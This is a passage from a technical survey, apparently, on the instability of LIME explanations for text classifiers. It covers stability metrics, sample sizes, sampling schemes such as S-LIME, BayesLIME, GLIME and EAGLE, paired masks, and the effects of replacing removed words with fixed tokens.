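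Grouping has the opposite weakness. If one occurrence of a word raises the output by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their shared coefficient can be zero. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, used a gradient method that scores every occurrence separately. They found that occurrences of the same word in a cancer pathology report could get weights of different sign and size, depending on context. LIME's default would give those occurrences a single weight, which would hide the differences.

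Splitting also increases the number of coefficients. The film review in Lopardo and colleagues' example has 99 tokens but 71 distinct words. A repeated word's effect may then be spread over several smaller coefficients, and noise can more easily change their ranking.

Some methods for language models use larger units instead. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) score whole sentences of a prompt because they consider a word ambiguous outside its sentence. Their method is not LIME, but using sentences as units in LIME would leave far fewer coefficients to estimate. It would also hide which word in a sentence mattered.

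### Word selection

When LIME selects ten words and fits again on those alone, the omitted words still affect the result. Words tend to stay or go together under LIME's draw, so the selected words take over part of the omitted words' effects. At very large bandwidths, with the variance of 1/4 and covariance of 1/12 found earlier, a regression of one omitted word's presence on $k$ selected ones gives each selected word a coefficient of $1/(k+2)$. If the omitted words' coefficients add up to $B$, refitting raises every selected coefficient by

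$$\frac{B}{k+2}.$$

Suppose a text has 50 distinct words and the 40 omitted ones have coefficients of 0.01 each. Then $B$ is 0.4 and each of the ten selected coefficients rises by 0.033. A selected word with a true coefficient of −0.02 gets +0.013 in the explanation. Using more masked texts would not correct this, because the shift remains even in the limit of infinitely many. With coin-toss masks, the covariance is zero and the shift disappears.

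Selection also turns small sampling errors into visible changes, because words near the cut-off enter and leave the list.

### Scoring stability

Measuring how stable an explanation is requires a score that compares two ranked lists of words. The simplest is top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked words that the two lists have in common. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. Both scores ignore order within the lists.

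Rank correlation compares the positions of all the words. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) runs LIME several times on the same document image and averages Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of runs. Spearman's correlation counts a swap between the first two places as much as a swap between the last two.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more importance to the top of the list. It computes the overlap at every depth and takes a weighted average. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, use a version for lists of finite length. For two lists $A$ and $B$ of $m$ words, it is

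$$\text{RBO} = \frac{|A_{1:m}\cap B_{1:m}|}{m}\,p^m + (1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{m}p^{\,i-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:i}\cap B_{1:i}|}{i},$$

where $A_{1:i}$ contains the first $i$ words of $A$. The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the top places. The term in front of the sum is necessary for short lists. Without it, two identical ten-word lists would score only 0.65 at $p = 0.9$.

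The next table scores three changes to a list of ten words.

| Score | First two words swap | Last two words swap | First word drops to tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Share of positions with the same word | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Swapping the top two words barely changes Spearman's correlation but lowers RBO with $p = 0.5$ by half of its maximum score. If those words have nearly equal coefficients, LIME will often swap them between runs, and the same runs will look stable under Spearman's correlation but unstable under RBO.

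*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares LIME's explanations for a description of heartburn before and after two words were changed. Nine measures of the similarity between the explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. The lowest came from a score the paper calls Kendall's tau distance. Its formula counts the positions at which the two explanations' ranked word lists have different words, whereas the usual Kendall distance counts pairs of words in reversed order. Inserting one word at the top of a list shifts all the others down, so every position differs even though the order of the other words is unchanged.

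They also searched for rewordings that would push the similarity below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50% on a dataset of medical symptoms, and the same classifier and explanation method, the search succeeded for 98% of texts when they used the Jaccard index and for 8% when they used RBO with $p = 0.9$. Such a success rate means little without the similarity measure and the threshold, and a fair comparison also needs the similarity between two runs on the unchanged text.

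### How many masked texts are enough?

Burger, Chen and Le (2023) made the main measurements on text in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers on each of three datasets, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 0.89 and 0.97. They then ran LIME on a selection of texts, using 1,000 to 7,000 masked versions of each, and compared each explanation with a baseline made from 5,000.

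| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity to baseline | Mean drop | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Medical symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 16.0% | 72.9% |
| Gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 18.0% | 75.5% |

The similarity score is presumably RBO, which the rest of the paper uses with $p$ set to 0.75, 0.49 and 0.32 for the three datasets. These values put 90% of the weight on the top five words of a film review, and 95% on the top three and top two words, respectively, of the shorter texts. At $p = 0.32$, swapping the first two words lowers the score by 68 points, so a mean drop of 18% could come from that swap in about a quarter of the comparisons, with nothing else changing. Because $p$ differs between the datasets, their percentages are not on a common scale.

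On IMDB, small changes in the number of masked texts noticeably changed the explanation when the number was below about 4,000, and increases above that helped less. For their later experiments, Burger and colleagues used 4,500 masked texts for film reviews, 2,500 for symptoms and 1,500 for gender bias. They argued that earlier work had greatly overestimated LIME's instability by using only 500.

The drops reflect noise in the baseline as well as the effect of sample size, because the baseline is itself a random run of 5,000 masked texts. Under the variance formula, a 1,000-text run typically differs from the baseline by 1.7 times as much as a second 5,000-text run would. The ratio is 1.06 for a 4,000-text run, 0.93 for a 7,000-text run, and still 0.7 for a run with unlimited masked texts. The formula also predicts that noise declines smoothly as the sample grows, so 4,000 is better read as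 the point where these scores levelled off than as a requirement for film reviews in general.

Burger and colleagues suggested that long texts need more samples to refine the linear model, and left the source of the instability for future work. The instability comes from random masks combined with a poor linear fit, and the effect is larger for long reviews because they contain more words with small, similar coefficients.

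Burger and colleagues used TextExplainer, a version of LIME in the ELI5 package, and describe its linear model as one "such as Logistic Regression". Its coefficients are therefore on a different scale from those of the standard LIME package, and its sampling variance may also differ, which limits comparison with the other results on LIME.

### Rerunning LIME and rewording the text

*Which LIME should I trust?* lists changed inputs, random sampling, repeated runs and changes to the model together as causes of instability, but they need different remedies. Using more masked texts makes repeated runs on the same text agree more closely. Rewording the text gives the classifier new inputs, which changes the limit that the explanation approaches as the number of masked texts grows, so using more of them would only estimate the new limit more precisely.

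Burger and colleagues measured both. Their algorithm, XAIFooler, replaces a few words with near-synonyms, keeps the predicted class the same and leaves the most important words alone. At each step it chooses the replacement that changes the explanation most. In one patient's description, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently", and "joint" (from "joint pain") fell from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking.

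The next table gives the share of top words that remained, averaged over the three classifiers. The top words are the top five for film reviews, the top three for symptoms and the top two for gender bias.

| Dataset | Rerun on the same text | Random rewording | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Medical symptoms | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Gender bias | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

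For film reviews, rerunning LIME on the unchanged text lost 17% of the top words and XAIFooler lost 27%, so nearly two thirds of the apparent loss from XAIFooler occurred without it. Random rewording was hardly worse than a rerun for the two datasets with longer texts, but it had a clear effect on the 11-word texts, where each word is a larger part of the input.

Even the remaining gap may overstate the effect of XAIFooler's rewording. The algorithm compares many candidates using noisy LIME runs and keeps the one with the lowest similarity, which favours candidates whose similarity came out low by chance. Unless the final score comes from a fresh run, that score will partly reflect this chance variation.

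Some changes in an explanation are too large to be noise. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, looked for the fewest word replacements that would alter an explanation. In a short post about dogs, they changed "play tennis" to "toy tennis". The coefficient of "tennis" rose from 0.04 to 3.04, and the word moved from seventh place to first. "Toy tennis" is odd English, so the new explanation may correctly describe how the classifier reacts to it.

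### Language models and long documents

Studies of large language models often use far fewer masked texts, because each one requires a call to an expensive model. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) fitted a weighted linear model to the outputs of three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1, varying the number of altered prompts. For all three, the weighted $R^2$ (the share of variation that the linear model accounts for) was highest with 32 altered prompts. The paper suggests 64 to 128 as a compromise.

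These figures measure fit, not stability, and a high $R^2$ from few samples can mislead. A linear model with ten words as features, fitted to pure noise and scored on the same samples, has an average $R^2$ of about 0.32 with 32 samples and 0.08 with 128. The peak at 32 could therefore reflect overfitting, unless the scores came from fresh prompts. With LIME's default masks, a residual standard deviation of 0.2 and 64 samples, the standard error of a coefficient would be about 0.07, so the order of two words would be reliable only if their coefficients differed by at least about 0.2.

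LIME can require too much computation to be practical for long documents. Dhaubhadel and colleagues had used it in earlier work on cancer pathology reports and noted how much computation it took to get stable results on such long texts. For their 2025 study, which combined about 13,000 explanations for each of two cancer types, they switched to the gradient method.

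## Sampling methods that make explanations more repeatable

The simplest way to make LIME's explanations more repeatable is to draw more masked texts, but each one requires a model call, and a standard run doesn't show whether it has drawn enough. Researchers have proposed tests for when to stop, error bars for the coefficients, and ways to learn more from each masked text. They ran nearly all their experiments on tables, images or artificial functions. Of the experiments described below, only one used text, a test on film reviews in an appendix to *GLIME*. Whether the other methods would help with text depends on how LIME draws and weights its masks for text.

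### Drawing until the order is settled

Zhou and colleagues reran ordinary LIME 100 times, and only three features appeared in every explanation. They then designed S-LIME, which keeps sampling until a new run would probably select the same features.

The lasso adds features one at a time, choosing the one most strongly correlated with whatever the current fit leaves unexplained. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be these correlations for the two leading candidates. Each is an average over $n$ samples, so by the central limit theorem their difference is approximately normal, with a variance $\hat v/n$ that S-LIME estimates from the same samples. Allowing for the error in a fresh run doubles that variance, so S-LIME accepts the leading feature if

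$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z\sqrt{2\hat v/n},$$

where $z = 1.645$ allows a 5% risk of reversal. If the test fails, S-LIME divides the observed difference by $\sqrt{2\hat v/n}$ to get $z_{\text{obs}}$, and starts again with

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z}{z_{\text{obs}}}\right)^2$$

samples. It can reuse the old ones.

The same rule applies to the gap between two coefficients. If the residual standard deviation is 0.2 and the bandwidth is very large, a gap of 0.01 in a run of 5,000 masked texts gives a $z_{\text{obs}}$ of 0.72, and the rule requires about 26,000 masked texts. A gap of 0.002 requires about 650,000. Two words with equal limit coefficients would pass the test only by chance, so S-LIME needs a cap on the number of samples.

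Zhou and colleagues used ordinary LIME and S-LIME to explain 50 cases from a table of breast cancer data 20 times each, with S-LIME capped at 10,000 samples. The average Jaccard index between runs rose from 0.90 with LIME to 0.98 with S-LIME for the top feature, but only from 0.80 to 0.84 for the top five. The gains were much larger for a network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. There the index was between 0.34 and 0.54 for ordinary LIME and between 0.78 and 1.0 for S-LIME with a cap of 100,000 samples, depending on how many features they compared. Ordinary LIME had only 1,000 samples in all these tests, so the results show that extra sampling helps, but not that S-LIME is more stable than LIME with an equally large fixed sample.

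Some of the instability comes from the lasso. Zhou and colleagues built an exactly linear model with coefficients of 1, 0.75 and 0.7 and ran the lasso on 1,000 noiseless samples. The second and third features entered in the wrong order in about 20% of runs, although ordinary least squares would have recovered all three coefficients exactly every time. With text, an analyst can avoid this problem by fitting all the words at once and applying the test to the gaps between their coefficients.

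### Reporting the uncertainty

A user may prefer to see how uncertain each coefficient is rather than pay for a settled list. BayesLIME, by Slack and colleagues, treats the masked predictions as noisy observations of a linear model:

$$y_i = \beta^{\top}z_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim N(0,\ \sigma^2/\pi_i).$$

The noise term represents the misfit between the linear model and the classifier. Before any predictions are observed, each coefficient has a normal distribution around zero with variance $\sigma^2$, which has the same effect as LIME's default ridge penalty of 1. After $n$ masked predictions, the coefficients have a joint distribution centred on LIME's estimates. BayesLIME uses this distribution to report a 95% credible interval for each coefficient, which takes no extra model calls. If the model's assumptions hold, the interval contains the coefficient with 95% probability.

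Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 samples and counting how often they contained the coefficient from a run with 10,000 samples. They did so 95.5% and 96.9% of the time on two tabular datasets, between 95.2% and 97.2% on handwritten digits, and between 91.4% and 94.8% on photographs.

For text, the intervals would be somewhat too narrow. If the residuals are equally large everywhere, the standard error is about 14% too small at the default bandwidth, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the limit coefficient in only about 91% of runs.

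Slack and colleagues also use a small first batch of $S$ samples to predict how many more are necessary:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S,$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted average squared residual, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. They call $W$ the width of the interval, but the formula treats it as the distance from the centre to either end. If a user means the full width, the total has to be four times as large.

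In tests on images of the digit 4, starting from 200 samples, the rule predicted that 200 to 5,000 samples were needed for the loosest target and 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones. The resulting intervals had close to the requested width. This spread is a good reason not to use one sample size for every input. For text, the formula's factor of 4 is too small because it assumes that a coin toss decides whether each word is masked. With a residual standard deviation of 0.2 and a target of ±0.01, the rule gives a total of about 6,100 masked texts, while the sandwich formula gives about 12,600 for a long text at the default bandwidth.

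### Moving the weights into the draw

LIME spends model calls on masked texts that it then largely ignores because their weights are small. GLIME draws those texts less often and gives every text it does draw the same weight. If $P(z)$ is the original probability of a mask and $\pi(z)$ its weight, the new probability is

$$\tilde P(z) = \frac{\pi(z)\,P(z)}{\sum_{u}\pi(u)\,P(u)} .$$

LIME minimizes an expected squared error, which is the average under $P$ of $\pi(z)$ times the squared residual. The unweighted average of the squared residual under $\tilde P$ equals this quantity divided by the average weight, so the same coefficients minimize both, provided the penalty is also divided by the average weight. With all weights equal to 1, the effective sample size rises to $n^2/n = n$, the number of model calls.

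Text LIME's weights depend only on how many words are missing, which makes the change easy. The analyst draws the number of removed words $s$ with probability proportional to its weight, then picks which $s$ words to remove at random as before. For a long text with equally large residuals everywhere, the variance of a coefficient is $\sigma^2/n$ times the following multiplier:

| Bandwidth | Weights applied after the draw | Weights moved into the draw |
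|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67 | 15 |
| 0.25 (default) | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.35 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| very large | 6 | 6 |

At the default bandwidth, about 3,650 masked texts would make explanations as repeatable as 5,000 do now, and at a bandwidth of 0.05, about 1,100 would be enough. The coefficients still converge to the same values as the number of masked texts grows.

*GLIME* reports far larger gains for images, where its weights are much more extreme. With 20 image patches and a width of 0.25, a picture missing one patch has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one missing ten has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Coin tosses almost never produce a picture missing fewer than two patches, so in a typical run of 1,000 samples the ridge penalty outweighs the data and pushes all the coefficients towards zero. On ImageNet photographs, LIME's top 20 patches had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 across random seeds even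 with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable lists with 200 to 400.

But some of that stability may be uninformative. At this setting, the paper's formula gives GLIME a probability of $1/(1+e^{-16})$, or 0.9999999, of keeping each patch, so only about one sample in 440,000 would lack any patch at all. A run of 2,000 samples would almost always contain only the unaltered picture. The ridge fit would then give every patch the same coefficient, and the software's way of breaking ties would decide the top 20. That list would be perfectly repeatable but contain no information about the model. The reported scores fit this pattern. With 128 samples, the Jaccard index fell from 0.95 at a width of 0.25 to 0.60 at 0.5 and 0.49 at 5. However, this remains a suspicion because the code may scale distances differently from the formula.

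The text experiment used a DistilBERT classifier and 100 IMDB film reviews. GLIME's top 20 words were more stable than LIME's at every width and sample size tested, with the largest advantage at small widths. At a width of 0.25, LIME's linear model had an $R^2$ close to zero, which suggests the weights were much smaller than the text package's defaults. With those defaults, the gain should be closer to the modest gain shown in the table.

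### Choosing informative masks

GLIME still draws each mask independently of the others. BayesLIME's focused sampling instead uses the masks already drawn to choose more informative new ones. It generates a pool of candidate masks, calculates how uncertain the linear model's prediction is for each, and draws the next batch mostly from the uncertain ones. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling needed 300 model calls to bring the explanation within a fixed distance of a 10,000-sample reference, while random sampling needed more than 450.

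Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, replace that heuristic with a criterion from information theory. Their method, EAGLE, picks the masks that are expected to reduce uncertainty about the coefficients most. Let $V = (Z^{\top}WZ + \lambda I)^{-1}$, which is the covariance matrix of the coefficients apart from the factor $\sigma^2$. Adding a mask $z$ with weight $\pi(z)$ changes $V^{-1}$ to $V^{-1} + \pi(z)\,zz^{\top}$, and the expected information gain works out as

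$$\tfrac12\log\left(1 + \pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz\right).$$

EAGLE therefore ranks candidates by $\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz$. The weight $\pi(z)$ favors candidates near the original input, and $z^{\top}Vz$ is large when $z$ involves combinations of words whose effect has not yet been estimated precisely. Focused sampling omits $\pi(z)$.

In the experiments, EAGLE started from 10 random samples and added 10 at a time from a pool of 1,000, up to 500. Chugh and colleagues compared the top five features between runs using the Jaccard index, averaged over 50 inputs per dataset. The first four datasets contain tabular data and the last two contain images.

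| Dataset | LIME | GLIME | BayesLIME | DLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.635 | 0.770 | 0.409 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.546 | 0.631 | 0.121 | 0.775 |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.559 | 0.674 | 0.155 | 0.822 |
| Magic | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.352 | 0.785 |
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.519 | 0.765 | – | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.920 | 0.755 | – | 0.825 |

EAGLE beat LIME on all six. GLIME was less stable than LIME on five, which contradicts the GLIME paper. The DLIME scores are a reason to treat these results with caution. DLIME avoids random sampling by clustering the training data and using the cases nearest to the input, so reruns on the same input should agree completely, yet it has the lowest scores on all four tables. Either the runs differed in more than their random draws, or the implementation of DLIME was unusual.

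Choosing masks also takes time. On COMPAS, 500 samples took LIME 0.11 seconds, EAGLE 8.2 and BayesLIME 14.6. LIME could draw about 37,000 ordinary samples in EAGLE's 8.2 seconds, which would be a better use of the time for a fast classifier. EAGLE makes more sense for a large language model, where a single call can take longer than the roughly 16 milliseconds EAGLE spends on each sample.

Neither $\pi(z)$ nor $V$ involves the model's predictions, so EAGLE's choice of masks depends on which masks it has already used but not on the model's predictions for them. This is the right approach if the model is linear with random noise, as Chugh and colleagues assume when they prove that the number of samples required grows in proportion to the number of features. But LIME's residuals come from interactions between words rather than random noise, and those interactions may matter most in masks that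 EAGLE does not favor.

Selective sampling can also change the limit coefficients. For the model that requires both "not" and "good", each word's coefficient in a long text equals the average share of the other words present, which is 63% at the default bandwidth. A sampler that favored more complete texts and raised this share to 80% would raise both coefficients from 0.63 to 0.80, however many texts it drew. An analyst can correct for this by dividing each mask's weight by how much more likely the sampler was to choose it than random sampling. But EAGLE always takes the highest-ranked candidates, so it has no simple selection probabilities for this correction. Slack and colleagues looked for such a bias in focused sampling on photographs and found the result very close to the random-sampling reference, but a text classifier with strong interactions could behave differently.

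### Tuning the bandwidth for stability

*OptiLIME* adjusts the bandwidth and leaves the sampling unchanged. Wider bandwidths make explanations more stable but worsen the fit, so the user chooses the lowest acceptable $R^2$, and OptiLIME searches for the widest bandwidth that reaches it. Because $R^2$ varies from run to run, the search uses Bayesian optimization, which is designed for noisy functions. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the search tried 20 random bandwidths and then 40 refinements, with a target $R^2$ of 0.9.

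One explanation then takes 60 LIME fits, but not necessarily 60 times as many model calls. The bandwidth affects only the weights, so an analyst can compute one set of masked predictions and reuse it for the fit at each bandwidth.

What the user gives up depends on the model. For the model that needs both "not" and "good", LIME's limiting fit in a long text has these values:

| Bandwidth | $R^2$ | Coefficient of each word |
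|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| very large | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With a target of 0.9, OptiLIME would set the bandwidth to about 0.1, narrower than the default. A target of 0.75 would allow any bandwidth. Both explanations could be stable, but the same word would have a coefficient of 0.80 in one and 0.50 in the other.

OptiLIME also gives different inputs different bandwidths, which makes their explanations harder to compare. The paper applies it to a model of death risk trained on health records from 14,407 people. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The model may well treat age differently in these two people, but the search also chose a wider bandwidth for the 65-year-old, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

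### Pairing each mask with its complement

The complement of a mask keeps exactly the words that the mask removes. Using a mask together with its complement can eliminate part of the sampling error without changing the bandwidth or choosing masks by their expected information.

To see why, write $x_j = z_j - \tfrac12$, which is $\tfrac12$ when word $j$ is present and $-\tfrac12$ when it is missing. Taking the complement reverses the sign of every $x_j$. Any model's output can be split into two parts:

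$$f(z) = \underbrace{\frac{f(z)+f(1-z)}{2}}_{\text{even}} + \underbrace{\frac{f(z)-f(1-z)}{2}}_{\text{odd}} .$$

The even part of the output is the same for a mask and its complement, while $x_j$ changes sign. Least squares computes the coefficients from sums of $x_j$ times the output, so within a pair the even part contributes $x_j\cdot\text{even} + (-x_j)\cdot\text{even} = 0$. These contributions cancel exactly with pairs and equal weights, but with independent masks they cancel only on average and add noise to each run.

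Interactions between two words belong to the even part. The model that needs both "not" and "good" is

$$z_1z_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2 + x_1x_2,$$

and only the last term makes LIME's coefficients vary. Pairing removes it. Without a ridge penalty, every run would give exactly one half for each of the two words and zero for the rest, as soon as the masks are varied enough to fit the line. Ordinary sampling at very large bandwidth leaves a standard error of 0.0097 after 5,000 masked texts.

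Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove the corresponding result for the regression that estimates Shapley values. If the model has no interactions among three or more features, paired sampling returns the exact Shapley values once the masks are varied enough. For a text with 35 distinct words, 34 suitable masks and their complements would be enough. That takes 68 model calls, plus one each for the complete text and the empty text. The proof requires a mask and its complement to be equally likely, as they are under the Shapley weights.

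They also prove that $n$ pairs never have a larger asymptotic variance than $n$ single masks. But $n$ pairs need twice as many model calls, so this guarantee does not extend to an equal number of calls. Let $E$ and $O$ be the contributions of the even and odd parts of the residual to the variance. With $n$ calls, the variance is proportional to $(E+O)/n$ for $n$ single masks and $2O/n$ for $n/2$ pairs. For the same number of calls, pairing therefore lowers the variance only if $E$ is larger than $O$.

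With coin-toss masks and equal weights, a model that responds only when three particular words are all present has $E = 3O$, so pairing halves the variance for the same number of model calls. If the model needs five words, pairing reduces the variance by only about 15%. If the residual were entirely odd, pairing would double the variance.

Mayer and Wüthrich checked their formulas on artificial functions with 4, 5 and 10 features, not on text or a trained classifier. They also studied a version that adds features in a random order and then in the reverse order. If no interaction involves more than two features, one order and its reverse give exact Shapley values. This version also gives exact values for a group of features that interact only in pairs, even when other, separate features interact in more complicated ways. In one such case, the regression version estimated a Shapley value of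 −0.8153 as −0.8593 after 100 paired samples. However, each pair of orders takes about $2d$ model calls, and in the 10-feature example the regression version was more accurate for the same number of calls.

Pairing also works for text LIME at very large bandwidths, where all masks have equal weight. LIME draws masks that remove $s$ words as often as masks that remove $d-s$, except that it never draws the complete text. At the default bandwidth, unequal weights spoil the cancellation. A text missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, while its complement, missing nine tenths, has a weight of 0.02. An analyst can restore the cancellation by giving both the same weight, but the coefficients then approach a different limit. Image LIME is better suited to pairing when it uses cosine distance, because coin tosses usually keep about half the patches, which gives a mask and its complement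 similar weights.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs to locate the boundary between predicted classes. It alters an input just enough to change the predicted class, then alters it back, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting points on either side of the boundary. On six tabular datasets with three kinds of neural network each, at least one of its four variants was the most faithful in 16 of the 18 combinations and ranked best for stability in 12. The coefficients describe where the predicted class changes, not how the probability responds to missing words. The method also relies on small numerical changes, which have no direct counterpart in deleting a word.

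### A repeatable answer can be wrong

The easiest way to make LIME repeatable is to use its software's setting for fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Every run then draws the same masks and returns the same coefficients, so any score that compares reruns is perfect, but the coefficients are no more accurate. In the earlier example with limit coefficients of 0.31 and 0.30, 37% of seeds would put the two words in the wrong order at 500 masked texts, and a user who fixes one of those seeds will see the wrong order every time.

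A stability test with several seeds, such as the ten in *GLIME*, can detect this problem but not an error that all the seeds share. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, the uncertainty about BayesLIME's coefficients goes to zero while the misfit of the linear model remains. Their test of BayesLIME's intervals also treats the result of a long LIME run as the truth, so it checks whether the intervals contain the values LIME converges to, but not whether those values describe the classifier well.

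The limit also depends on what replaces a missing word. In "Not bad overall", the coefficient for "bad" is 0.14 with deletion and 0.34 when the gap is refilled. With enough masked texts, BayesLIME would put a very narrow interval around either coefficient, and neither interval would contain the other number.

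## Using a fixed token in place of a removed word

An analyst can replace each removed word with the same neutral token, instead of deleting the word or averaging the model's predictions over its possible replacements. Like deletion, this takes one model call per masked text, but it keeps the text at its original length. How close the prediction comes to that average depends on what the model has learned about the token, which is often very little.

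### What each kind of removal does to the input

| Way of removing a word | What the model receives in its place | Positions of later words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Shift forward |
| Unknown-word token | The token for words outside the vocabulary | Unchanged |
| Padding token | The token that fills short texts up to a common length | Unchanged |
| Mask token | The token that a masked language model learns to replace | Unchanged |
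| Zero vector | An embedding consisting of zeros | Unchanged |
| Attention masking | The original word, which no other position can attend to | Unchanged |

Deleting "not" from "not bad overall" moves "bad" from second place to first, and a transformer takes position into account. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking instead of deletion for this reason, and because the shortened text would have to be split into tokens again. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) also uses attention masking, on models that take both images and text as input, because it excludes a token, while a substitute such as a black patch still carries information.

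Replacing a word with a fixed token and masking it from attention can give different results even in a single attention layer. In the earlier three-word example, replacing the third word with an unknown-word token lowered the output from 0.5 to 0.33. Attention masking leaves only the other two words, which have equal weights and values of 2 and −1. The output stays at 0.5, so the third word seems to have no effect.

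The effect of replacing a word with a padding token depends on whether the software excludes padding from attention. It usually does, and the replacement then has the same effect as attention masking. If it doesn't, the model processes an embedding that it may hardly have used in training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes replacement with padding tokens as common practice when computing Shapley values for text classifiers.

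Most large language models are autoregressive (they predict each token from those before it) and have no mask token, so researchers have to choose a substitute. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses padding tokens with attention left on, and avoids the tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text because these can attract a lot of attention whatever the content. But the padding token it uses for the Qwen models is also an end-of-text token, so the problem may remain there. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) inserts a mask token into the prompt and states that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. That would be true of a model trained to treat the token as missing information, but ordinary next-token training does not teach this.

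In two checks, the way words were removed made little difference to comparisons between explanation methods. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared attention masking with random replacement tokens. Random tokens made little difference for Mistral 7B and made explanations slightly less faithful for GPT-2, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same for both models. *Jacobian Scopes* found that its main conclusion held with padding tokens instead of zero vectors. But these results are averages over many texts, and the ranking of words in a single explanation could still change.

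### One output instead of an average

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Knockout* that filling a gap with one value amounts to putting all the probability on that value. For a nonlinear model, the resulting prediction generally differs from the average prediction over the possible values, even if the fill value is itself an average.

Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and converts the total $x$ to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Two words, with scores of 4 and −2, are equally likely to fill a gap, and the rest of the text scores 0. The classifier outputs 0.98 with the first word and 0.12 with the second, so its expected prediction is 0.55. A fixed token with the average score of 1 gives 0.73.

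If the classifier reported the total score instead, both calculations would give 1. The difference comes from the curvature of $\sigma$. For replacement scores with mean $\mu$ and a small variance $v$,

$$E[\sigma(x)] - \sigma(\mu) \approx \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\mu)\,v .$$

With replacement scores of 2 and 0, the average output is 0.69, so the difference shrinks from 0.18 to 0.04.

An analyst could pick a token score that gives exactly 0.55, but it would be wrong for other texts. Here are the scores that the token would need if the same two replacements were equally likely in three different texts:

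| Score of the rest of the text | Average output | Token score needed |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −1.1 |

In a transformer, unlike in this classifier, a token's effect can depend on the words around it. A transformer could therefore produce the right average in all three texts, but only if it had been trained to.

Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove features that is consistent with the axioms of probability is to average the model's predictions over the conditional distribution of the missing features. They also prove that several other approaches approximate this average. A fixed token has one advantage, which they formalize in a shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020). They call a function a subset extension of a model if it accepts any subset of the features and agrees with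 the model when all of them are present. Fixed-token replacement always gives a subset extension because it uses the original model, whereas a separately trained substitute may not.

### A token the model never learned

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token and comparing the two predictions. No example in the sentiment training data contained the mask token, so the prediction for it depends largely on the model's initial weights, the random seed and the training settings.

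An older form of the objection is that nobody can tell whether accuracy falls because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing for a single trained model, since replacing the words is what changed its prediction. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but an explanation based on these replacements partly reflects accidents of training.

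Pretraining with a mask token helps only a little. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) note in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that masked language models are usually pretrained with 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, and that fine-tuning on complete texts may erase what they learned about the mask token. They tested this by masking every token, which leaves only the length of the text as information. A model that handles the mask token properly should then do at least as well as always choosing the most common class, but RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

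The expectation over replacements offers another test. If masks are drawn independently of the texts, its average over many masked texts equals the average prediction for the complete texts:

$$E\big[E[f(T)\mid \text{kept words}]\big] = E[f(T)],$$

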